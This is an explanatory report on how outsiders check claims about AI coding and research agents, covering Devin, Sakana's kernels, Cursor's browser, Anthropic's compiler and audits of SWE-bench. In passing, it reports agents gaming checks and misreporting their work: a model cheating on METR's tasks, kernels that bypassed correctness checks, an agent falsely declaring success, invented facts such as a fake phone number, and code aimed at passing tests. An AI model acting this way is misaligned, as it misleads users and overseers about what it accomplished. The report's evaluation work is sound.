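# Independent evaluation of AI agents that write software and do research

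## What is claimed for autonomous agents, and what would count as independent confirmation?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Companies sell agents that write software and that, the companies say, do research with little human help. In an independent evaluation, people outside the company test such claims by choosing the tasks, running the agent, grading the work or controlling what is published. Few evaluations meet all four conditions, so some are more independent than others.

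A handful of organisations do much of this work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what the most advanced agents can do. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it a good deal of free model access. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress and has recently tried agents on its own staff's work. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) launched CRUX, a Princeton-led project in which researchers give agents a few long, realistic tasks and read the logs closely. Artificial Analysis, a commercial firm, runs the same tests on many companies' models and publishes rankings. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models. The Institute helps fund METR, and Institute staff have co-written CRUX's papers, so agreement between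 these groups is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between groups with no ties.

### From an instruction to a graded result

The model only produces text. Software called the scaffold passes it instructions, keeps a record of earlier steps and connects it to tools. When the model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and feeds the output back as text. The model then writes the next command, and this repeats until the model signals that the job is finished or the budget runs out.

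The same model can score differently in different scaffolds, so a result applies to the whole combination of model, scaffold, tools and limits on time and money. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a CRUX study of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. The agent had a Linux machine, the open web, six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate allowance for graphics processors. Some people suspected that a weak scaffold explained the poor results, so the team repeated one of the two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and got similar results.

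Suppose an agent is asked to fix an open-source invoicing program that crashes on any invoice dated 29 February. The agent gets a copy of the code, the text of a user's complaint and a command line. It finds the file that handles dates, writes a short script that triggers the crash, changes a few lines, runs the tests that came with the project and reports that the bug is gone. A separate program then copies the changed code onto a clean machine and runs tests that the agent could not see. Some check that the crash no longer happens, and others check that nothing else has broken. If all of them pass, the task counts as solved. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, and the headline number is usually the share of tasks that the agent solved.

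In a working project, the same change would arrive as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers accept (merge) or reject. Maintainers care about things that tests rarely cover, such as whether the next person will understand the fix, so a change can pass every hidden test and still be unacceptable to any maintainer.

Fixing the crash is a verifiable task, because a program can check the outcome. Much of research is open-ended and needs expert judgment, because someone has to choose the hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle the question and notice when an approach has failed. Agents do much better on verifiable tasks. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents completed all of the engineering, but expert graders rejected both of the resulting papers. In November 2026, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier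 model on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. The claim that "agents can do research" may therefore hold for the verifiable parts of research but not for the open-ended parts.

### Five kinds of claim

Most claims about agents take the form of a benchmark score, a demonstration, an accepted paper, an internal usage figure or a speed-up in research.

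Benchmark scores are the easiest claims to check. Prime Intellect, an AI company, reported in 2026 that its agents had beaten the human baseline on the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anyone with the hardware can time the winning recipe. Interpreting such a score is harder. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a task precise enough to score automatically can also be trained for, and that test questions often leak into training data, a problem known as contamination. They add that scores can also be too low, when an agent that could do the work gets stuck on a login puzzle or a rate limit.

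A demonstration is a single impressive job. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described one in which an early tester used the model to move 680,000 lines of code to a new form in less than a day. Anthropic estimated that this would take an engineering team weeks. To judge the claim, an outsider would want to know how many attempts came before it, how often a person stepped in and whether the new code kept working. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed reports of such demonstrations and found that the reports often come only from the people who ran them.

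In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three manuscripts generated by its AI Scientist-v2 system for blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. In this case the public knows how many manuscripts were submitted, but Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer could easily generate and submit many papers, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest.

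Internal usage figures describe how much a company's own staff use or value an agent. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used a staff survey as part of its argument that the company's models posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to establish much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and other later evidence supported it. An outside reviewer can thus accept a company's claim but reject the company's argument for it, and a summary that reported only METR's agreement would omit its criticism.

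Claims that agents speed up research are the boldest and the hardest to check. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues looked for this contribution in OpenAI's 81-page system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, and did not find it. Even with a full account, the time saved would still be hard to confirm, because nobody carried out the same project without GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison.

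### Five questions about any check

Whatever the kind of claim, five questions show how independent a check of it is:

1. Who chose the tasks?
2. Who ran the agent?
3. Who graded the work?
4. Who paid for the check, or gave access to the agent?
5. Who could edit or withhold the result?

Larkspur, an invented company, announces that its agent fixes 40 of 50 bugs in an invoicing program. A university group offers to check, and Larkspur gives it the 50 bugs, the hidden tests and free use of the agent. Their contract lets Larkspur correct factual errors but not stop publication. The group runs everything on its own computers and finds that the agent fixes 39 of the bugs.

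The group has now confirmed that Larkspur counted correctly and that the agent works on other people's machines. It has not confirmed that the agent fixes four bugs in five in general, because Larkspur may have picked bugs that suited its agent or written tests that let poor fixes through. The group therefore runs the agent on 50 bugs drawn at random from those that users reported after the model's training ended, which removes the risk of contamination, and asks the program's maintainers which fixes they would merge. They would merge 22. Both results were reported honestly, but only the second measures what a buyer wants to know. If the contract had let Larkspur block publication, the public might have seen only the first.

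In practice, an evaluation can be only partly independent. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) tested it on five tasks, unpaid, over ten business days of access. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Three weeks earlier, METR (2026) had assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 on much the same terms, but relied primarily on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and used a few tests of its own as a supplement. For most of that evidence, the answer to the first three questions was "the developer". An outside expert's review of a company's figures is useful, but it is closer to checking the company's records than to taking new measurements.

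A developer's right to edit a report also matters, though its effect is less predictable than one might expect. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The approved version still reported that METR had caught the model cheating on its tasks more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same scaffold. Anthropic held a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR, but it removed nothing.

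METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Anthropic used its redaction rights more heavily on this report, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions, so readers can at least see where they are taking METR's word.

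Companies can also cite an outside check as support for more than it tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 stated that the company's measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in its pace of development. It added that external testing was "consistent with this determination", which is a much weaker claim than that the testing confirmed it. METR, one of the outside testers, had looked at whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research, so the statement about external testing had some basis. But METR also wrote that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

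People disagree most about money and access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It expects evaluators, among other things, to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and some of its people have close social ties to AI company employees. METR itself discloses these ties, which would require an accountant to step aside.

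The objection about authority is hard to answer for unreleased models, which outsiders can't test without the developer's consent, but it is much weaker once a model is on sale. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by the standard the organisation applies to its employees. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. Epoch chose the tasks, set the standard and needed no company's approval of its verdict.

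Having an outsider run an evaluation does not guarantee good grading. OpenAI designed GDPval, a benchmark of long professional tasks, for experts to grade by hand. Kapoor and colleagues note that most people now quote results from GDPval-AA, a version run independently by Artificial Analysis, in which a language model does the grading instead.

### Once more, and every time

Larkspur's two checks also illustrate the scientific distinction between reproduction and replication. Reproduction means getting a study's results again from its own data and code, and the first check, which used the company's bugs and tests, comes close to that. Replication means testing the claim again with new code, new data or both, as the second check did. Reproduction catches miscounts and invented numbers, but it cannot show that a finding was sound or that it holds beyond the original material. The agents that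 Kirgis and colleagues studied supplied code to regenerate every result in their papers. One of the experts who rejected the papers objected that a few failed experiments could not support the agent's sweeping negative conclusion, a problem that rerunning the code would not have exposed.

Demonstrations are hard to repeat in either sense. Kapoor and colleagues defend them as a source of early warning, but concede that most have a sample of one and that outsiders cannot cleanly reproduce them. If the agent had internet access, outsiders also cannot recreate the original conditions, because a year later the answer may be online.

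A single success shows that an agent has a capability, meaning it can do a task at least sometimes. Reliability means it does the task nearly every time. One success in twenty tries may be enough to alarm a government that needs to know what agents may soon make possible, but it is useless to someone who wants to leave an agent alone with a company's accounts, because that requires reliability.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 15 models and two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The paper used four tests borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it copes with small changes such as a reworded request or a renamed database field, whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds,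 and how much damage it does when it fails.

Anthropic also reported that Opus 5.5 succeeded 39 times out of 40 when asked to cut the loading times of a web app. This is strong evidence that the model is consistent on one job, which Anthropic itself chose and ran. It doesn't show how the model would do on somebody else's app, or on a project made up of dozens of such jobs, where the small chances of failure add up.

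## Do public demonstrations hold up when outsiders check them?

Public demonstrations usually hold up only in part. When outsiders examined four of the best-known ones, they mostly found working software that did less, or had needed more help, than the announcement suggested.

### Devin, the "first AI software engineer"

Cognition, an American start-up, announced an agent called Devin on 12 March 2024. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) gave two main pieces of evidence for its ability. Devin had solved 13.86% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs and requests from open-source projects. The best earlier system had solved 1.96% without being told which files to edit. Wu also wrote that Devin could do real jobs from Upwork, a website where customers hire freelancers, and included a video of it doing one.

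According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), published three days after the launch, Devin solved 79 of 570 randomly chosen benchmark problems, with a limit of 45 minutes on each and no human input. Cognition also published Devin's code edits, so anyone could rerun the tests on them. The report described failures, including one where Devin had to make the same change to every dataset in a library but missed two. Cognition also acknowledged that the models underlying Devin had been trained on data from the well-known projects used in the benchmark.

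Cognition's video of Devin had no such backing. Carl Brown, a developer for over 37 years according to freeCodeCamp's *The ultimate dev skill is integration testing*, went through it step by step on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs. The customer had asked for instructions for running a computer-vision model on Amazon's cloud service. Devin did some real work, but Brown pointed out that it never received that request and produced no such instructions. It spent part of the video fixing errors in files that did not exist in the public code it was supposed to be using, and Brown inferred that it had written those files itself and was correcting its own mistakes. The README file that came with the code already explained what to do. Brown accused Cognition of lying, and the trade press reported the accusation, including 80 Level in *First AI software engineer creators are accused of lying*.

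Brown had only the video to work from, because few people could use Devin at that point. After Cognition opened Devin to paying customers, Husain, Flath and Whitaker gave it 20 tasks from their team's own work at Answer.AI, a research company (*Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, 2025). Three succeeded, 14 failed and three were inconclusive.

Two of the successes were small new programs. Devin copied data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet, guiding the user through Google's menus, and it built a planet tracker for someone who sent all the instructions from a phone. The third was a research task about Discord bots, where the code contained errors but the user only wanted the general idea.

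All five of Answer.AI's attempts to have Devin change an existing project failed. In three of them, Devin could not properly use nbdev, a tool Answer.AI relies on for writing software in notebooks, so a team with more common tools might have had better results. But Devin also had trouble with tasks where unfamiliar tools were not the problem. It got stuck reading web pages while collecting 25 papers from Google Scholar, and its security review of fewer than 700 lines of code reported both real and invented flaws.

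Some of the failures wasted a lot of time. One user wanted Devin to put several applications in a single deployment on the hosting service Railway, which does not allow this. Devin spent over a day trying and made up Railway features. Another user spent several hours working through Devin's attempts at one feature, then gave up and wrote it in about 90 minutes. A colour theme for a web page looked fine until its user tried to modify it and found that it did nothing and the page was showing the default colours. The team also could not predict which tasks Devin would complete, even when they resembled tasks it had completed before.

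Three successes in 20 is 15%, close to the 13.86% that Cognition had reported on a very different set of tasks. The match is partly luck. Still, the benchmark score was reason to expect Devin to fail most of the time, while the videos gave the opposite impression.

A Stanford researcher who builds and evaluates agents had a similar experience. *Hands-on Experience with Devin* describes two people's use of Devin during a one-month subscription, and sorts the failures into communication, awareness of the current situation, planning, and awareness of the working environment. It gives no success rate and draws partly on Answer.AI's cases, so it is weaker confirmation than a second trial with its own count. The researcher still considered Devin a solid step forward, and had not managed to use any other outside agent across multiple sessions.

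Cognition's own later account, *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025), is more favourable. It reported that Devin had merged hundreds of thousands of pull requests and that customers included Goldman Sachs and Santander. It also reported that 67% of Devin's pull requests were now merged, up from 34% a year earlier. The company thought Devin was best at work with clear requirements and checkable results that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours, such as fixing known security flaws or moving old code to a newer language. It was still weak when requirements were ambiguous or changed partway through.

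Nobody outside Cognition has confirmed these figures, and Devin itself helped compile the metrics. The merge rate can also rise without the agent improving, because customers learn which tasks to stop giving it. But Cognition and the outside testers disagree less than they seem to. If only 34% of pull requests were merged a year earlier, most of Devin's work was going unused around the time Answer.AI tried it. Cognition's list of Devin's weaknesses also overlaps with what the outsiders found.

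All of this evidence is about older agents. Kapoor and colleagues asked a much newer one, Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw scaffold, to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. In about 45 minutes the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app, which Apple approved ten days later. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules, the researchers' own safeguards or a software crash, and once because the agent lost track of login details it already had.

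In 2024, Devin probably would not have completed so many unfamiliar steps. But the app has a sound switch that does nothing, and the logs show that the agent gave Apple a made-up phone number. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

### Sakana's fast kernels

In February 2025 Sakana AI, the company behind the AI Scientist, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes CUDA kernels. These are small programs that carry out operations, such as multiplying two matrices, on Nvidia's graphics chips. According to Import AI (2025), the system wrote many versions of a kernel, kept a record of the optimised ones and combined them into new versions. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard ones in PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models.

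Outsiders could examine Sakana's kernels, and within days they had discredited its claim of large speed-ups. One user of the social network X noticed that some kernels bypassed the check for correct answers. Another test found a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a speed-up, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, blamed an error in Sakana's code. He added that Sakana had run its measurements twice with wildly different results, which should have made the team doubt them.

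Sakana accepted the criticism and apologised in a statement that Hackster added to its story, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company acknowledged further loopholes in the benchmark's tasks, and said it had closed many of them and would revise its paper.

This kind of error is easy to make when a program both generates the candidates and keeps the fastest. A kernel that skips the calculation will beat any kernel that performs it, so a search for speed tends to select kernels that exploit flaws in the correctness check. The largest speed-ups therefore most needed rechecking. Some of the smaller gains may have been real, but the headline range could not be trusted once the check had failed.

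### Cursor's browser

Cursor makes a popular program for writing code with AI. In January 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Cursor engineer Lin, described hundreds of agents that had worked together for about a week and produced over a million lines of code for a web browser "from scratch". Michael Truell, the chief executive, said publicly that the browser "kind of works". Goldman (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that the agents had no human help.

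Two days after Lin's post, a pseudonymous developer, embedding-shapes, tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that the developer then checked the latest 100 commits (saved changes to the code) and could not find one that compiled cleanly. Cursor had supplied no build instructions and had not marked any version as working. The developer acknowledged that Lin's post never explicitly claimed the browser worked.

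Three days later, Cursor had added instructions, and Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them and got a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign. Willison's own website was legible, with some misplaced quotation marks. Willison, a programmer, was impressed because he had predicted a browser of roughly this quality for 2029.

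Both checks were probably accurate. In an interview with Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, the engineer explained that the team had deliberately let agents save code with small errors because insisting on perfect code at every step slowed everything down. Other agents usually fixed the errors soon afterwards. Something might therefore be broken at almost any moment, so somebody needed to prepare a clean version before publishing the code, which Cursor had not done.

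The interview also revealed that agents had used outside libraries in the browser described as built "from scratch". They used Taffy for part of the page layout and another library to run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. JavaScript was switched off in the version Lin demonstrated, although Truell had listed a custom JavaScript engine among the browser's features. Lin said the browser was built to test the scaffold and was never meant for real use.

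"No human help" needs a similar qualification, because it describes the week-long run but not the whole project. Lin later wrote in *Towards self-driving codebases* that nobody intervened once the run had started. Before that, the team had tried several designs that failed. A single agent lost track of the work and kept declaring success. Twenty agents coordinating through a shared file got through about as much work as one to three. People diagnosed these problems, redesigned the scaffold and rewrote the instructions between runs.

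embedding-shapes then built a rival. According to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, it took one person and one agent three days and 20,000 lines of code, without any outside Rust libraries (Rust is the programming language that both projects used). It could display ordinary web pages. The two browsers do not have the same features, so this is not a fair race, but it is a good reason not to be impressed by a million lines of code or by the number of agents that wrote them.

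### Anthropic's compiler

A compiler translates code people write into instructions a processor can run. In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code and passed 99% of the tests in most of the collections he tried. It could also build a working version of Linux, an operating system with millions of lines of code.

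Carlini listed the compiler's shortcomings in the same post. It used GCC, the established free compiler, to compile one small part of Linux's start-up code for ordinary PC processors. The demonstration in the video also used GCC's tools for the final steps of turning code into a program. Even with every optimisation on, the new compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC did with every optimisation off. Carlini tried hard to get the agents to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

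Carlini also disclosed that most of his effort went into building tests and an environment that would keep the agents on course. When the 16 agents tried to compile Linux, for instance, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test program that compiled most of Linux with GCC and only a random remainder with the new compiler. If Linux failed to run, the fault had to involve the remainder, and the agents could narrow it down further. This let each agent work on a different bug, but it was possible only because a finished, trusted C compiler already existed.

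Anthropic released the code and its full history, which Lattner (2026), the creator of Clang, another major C compiler, examined in *The Claude C Compiler*. He considered the project a milestone and compared the result to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. He also thought that the agents had in effect translated large parts of existing compilers that were in the model's training data. That qualifies Carlini's description of the project as "clean-room", which he based on the agents having no internet access. More seriously, Lattner found design choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests, and concluded that the compiler would not work well much beyond them. He thought its public list of bugs supported this. Kapoor and colleagues cite the first entry on that list, "Hello world does not compile", which refers to the tiny program that beginners write first.

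Reactions were polarised, and Kapoor and colleagues trace this to confusion about what the project was meant to measure. Carlini wanted to test what models could just barely do, and his evidence on that is strong. People who judged the project as a compiler they might use were right to be disappointed, but Carlini had said it was not yet a replacement for a real compiler.

### What a success leaves unknown

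An agent that rarely succeeds can still produce an excellent demonstration if its developer tries often enough. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, an agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

Answer.AI's trial of Devin shows how early successes could mislead even an honest observer. Devin succeeded at the first two tasks the team tried. A video of only those tasks would have been accurate, but it would have given a badly wrong idea of how the next 18 would go.

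Lin and Carlini both disclosed something about earlier attempts. Carlini had given previous Claude models the same challenge, and the best one, Opus 4.5, passed large test suites but could not compile any big real project. This makes it less likely that Opus 4.6 succeeded by luck, but it does not show how often 16 copies of Opus 4.6 would succeed if someone repeated the project.

The choice of task matters as much as the number of attempts. Browsers, compilers and kernels all come with detailed specifications or existing programs to compare against, so agents can check their own progress. Lin chose a browser partly for that reason. In another case from the survey by Kapoor and colleagues, a Cloudflare engineer used Claude to rebuild most of Next.js, a popular tool for making websites, for about $1,100. Other programmers pointed out that the project had relied heavily on existing tests. Success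 on such tasks is good evidence that agents can do other well-specified tasks, but much weaker evidence that they can handle a project whose customer has not decided what to build.

Human help can determine whether an agent succeeds, so a report that leaves it out can be seriously misleading. In one experiment in the same survey, researchers asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to train a small AI model to behave like a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and produced solutions that only appeared to meet the goal. With a person guiding it, Claude Code succeeded, and the trained model could handle kinds of computation that it had not seen in training.

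To learn whether a result works beyond the cases shown, outsiders have to try it on a case the developer did not pick, as Willison did by loading his own website. They can do this only if the developer releases something that runs. An OpenAI employee described an agent that worked for 25 hours and wrote 35,000 lines of code for a design tool, but Kapoor and colleagues found no independent evaluation of the tool and no live version to try.

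## How do coding benchmarks score an agent, and how can a score mislead?

A benchmark avoids some of the problems of a demonstration because every developer's agent gets the same tasks. The best-known coding benchmarks are based on SWE-bench, which academic researchers released in 2023. The researchers built it from the ordinary history of software projects, which makes its tasks realistic but also causes most of its faults.

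### How a bug report becomes a test question

SWE-bench uses 12 open-source Python projects. Users report bugs and request features in public posts called issues, and contributors respond with pull requests. Each task comes from a pull request that the maintainers merged and that changed the project's tests, as Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* for Epoch AI.

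One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Somebody had pointed out that Django's login code queried the database even when it had no username to look up. The accepted fix made the code stop early if the username or password was missing. Turning a fix like this into a task takes four steps:

1. Restore the project's code to its state just before the fix.
2. Keep the text of the issue as the agent's instructions.
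3. Set aside the contributor's fix, known as the gold patch, as the reference answer.
4. Set aside the tests that will decide the result, and sort them into two groups.

Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. For the Django task, such a test could attempt a login without a username and check that the database receives no query. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the fix and should still pass after it, so they catch new damage, as in the invoicing example.

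The agent sees the old code and the issue, but not the gold patch or the tests. Its code does not have to resemble the gold patch, but it must pass every test in both groups, so an agent that fails one test gets the same zero as an agent that did nothing.

Contributors write tests to check their own fix, often after discussing the details with the maintainers. Those tests may fail a different fix that is just as good, or pass a worse one.

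### Verified and Pro

OpenAI noticed early on that SWE-bench could make agents look worse than they were. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that some tests rejected correct fixes, some issues were too vague, and some tests failed only because of how the computer was set up. In 2024 the company had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to a problem, and kept the 500 that seemed fair. Those 500 became SWE-bench Verified, which most leading developers later cited when they released models.

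Verified mostly tests small repairs. According to Brand and Denain, the engineers estimated that 91% of the tasks would each take someone who knew the code an hour or less. Nearly half the tasks come from Django alone. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, designed SWE-Bench Pro to be harder and more varied. It has 1,865 longer tasks, some from private code, according to the software company Tessl. The public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. To make the hidden tests fairer, Pro gives the agent a list of requirements that the original issue did not contain.

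OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. In July it withdrew that recommendation. By then the best score on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### What the audits found

OpenAI's February audit covered 138 Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

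The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI examined, which it chose because they were the most likely to be faulty. It found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500 in Verified. The remaining 362 may contain more.

In the July audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of Pro's 731 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. It counted 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) when AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, and 249 (34.1%) when five engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of Pro is broken lies between these two figures. It did not review the other 445 tasks further.

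OpenAI sorts the faults into four kinds. One kind is overly strict tests, which require details that are not in the instructions. For example, one task in Verified is to improve pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The hidden tests load a function called "get_annotation", but that name appears nowhere in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

Underspecified instructions leave out whole requirements. A contributor to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems in one function in a single pull request. The task in Verified describes only one of the problems, but the tests cover all three. Agents often fixed only the described problem, so they failed the tests.

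Low-coverage tests don't check everything a task requires, so incomplete work can pass. One task in Pro is to change NodeBB, a program for running online forums, so that people with an invitation can register without an email address. An outside auditor pointed out that both relevant tests supply an email address anyway.

Misleading instructions point to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes another task in Pro, which concerns how OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, writes out a table of contents. The instructions show one space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

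Low-coverage tests raise scores, and the other faults usually lower them. Both effects can be large. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing solutions on SWE-bench Verified. In the other direction, *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) found that in 25 of the 98 graded tasks in the SWE-Milestone benchmark, a test depended on a name or file location that the agent had not been given and could not work out. Parts of a project with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests left the ranking of the agents largely unchanged, so a benchmark can rank agents fairly even when its percentages are wrong.

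### How well the audits agree

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that a much lower share of Verified's problems were faulty. In 2025 Brand and Denain found 85 problems that none of the five best entries on the leaderboard had solved. They checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 suggested that about 6% of the benchmark was faulty, and including problems that only one or two entries had solved raised the estimate to 10%. They settled on a range of 5% to 10%.

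OpenAI's 16% is probably closer to the truth, because OpenAI examined more than three times as many problems, with several engineers on each. It also ran o3 on each problem 64 times, so it could pick out problems that an agent solves only occasionally, perhaps by guessing what the tests require. Both audits started from problems that agents tend to fail, so neither was likely to find tests that are too easy to pass.

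Outsiders also criticised Pro before OpenAI did. The day after OpenAI recommended it, one person posted an audit of 100 random tasks on an online forum and urged people not to switch. The most common fault they found was tests that checked too little. They relied on Claude for much of the analysis, so the individual verdicts deserve some caution. Another outsider checked the whole set and reported that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow.

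That range is lower than OpenAI's 27% to 34% partly because OpenAI also counted tasks with low-coverage tests, which do not make a task unsolvable. Such tests were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks in the agent-assisted review and 9.4% in the engineers' review. Without those tasks, OpenAI's figures fall to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of the outsider's range.

### What a score of 80.3% can hide

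A score of 80.3% on 731 tasks is 587 passes. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks are broken, at most 482 are sound. Even if the agent solved every sound task, at least 105 of its passes were on broken ones. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, the minimum is 56.

Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes. The engineers considered them the main fault in about 69 tasks. Even if an agent passed all of those with incomplete work, at least 36 of its passes would be on tasks with other faults. An agent may have guessed a missing name from the style of the surrounding code, remembered the answer from training, or copied it from the project's later history, as some models have done on this benchmark. The engineers may also have called some tasks broken that a good programmer could solve honestly.

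We can't tell from the arithmetic which of these explanations is right, or what the agent would score on a repaired version of Pro. Stricter tests would expose incomplete work, but clearer instructions would turn some failures into passes. The agent passed at least 105 broken tasks, and the true number is higher by one for each sound task it failed.

The same calculation raises more suspicion on Verified. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model solved 475 of the benchmark's 500 problems (95%). Since about 82 problems are faulty, the model must have passed at least 57 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible for even the most capable person or model. Low-coverage tests are unlikely to explain many of these passes, because OpenAI had chosen problems that o3 struggled with.

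### Answers seen in training

Contamination probably explains at least some of those passes. Every project in Verified is public, and half the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so a model's training data may have included the fix, the tests or a later discussion of both.

OpenAI first noticed this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company thought almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new Django setting called "edit_only", which the issue did not clearly specify. The model wrote in its reasoning that a setting with this name might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2, so it had evidently learned about Django's later development in training.

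OpenAI then tested how much three models remembered of the Verified problems: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each problem and 15 turns to draw the answer out of each model. Other models judged whether the answers came from memory or GPT-5 had revealed too much, and staff checked the strongest cases by hand.

All three models had memorised at least some problems. GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for the Django login bug exactly when given the task's number and part of a sentence from the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. Given only a task number, Gemini 3 Flash recalled the new code and the line numbers where it belonged.

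These examples prove exposure but don't show how much it raised scores, since a model that remembers a fix may also have been able to work it out. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, because they had information that the instructions left out. Contamination and flawed tests therefore make each other worse. A test that requires an unstated name is easy for a model that remembers the project's later code but nearly impossible for one that has never seen it.

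OpenAI originally argued for switching to Pro partly because it found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

### An auditor with models of its own

OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audits. When it rejected SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Fable 5 held the record at 80.3%, while OpenAI's rival model scored 58.6%, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. OpenAI published the audit in the same week that it released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

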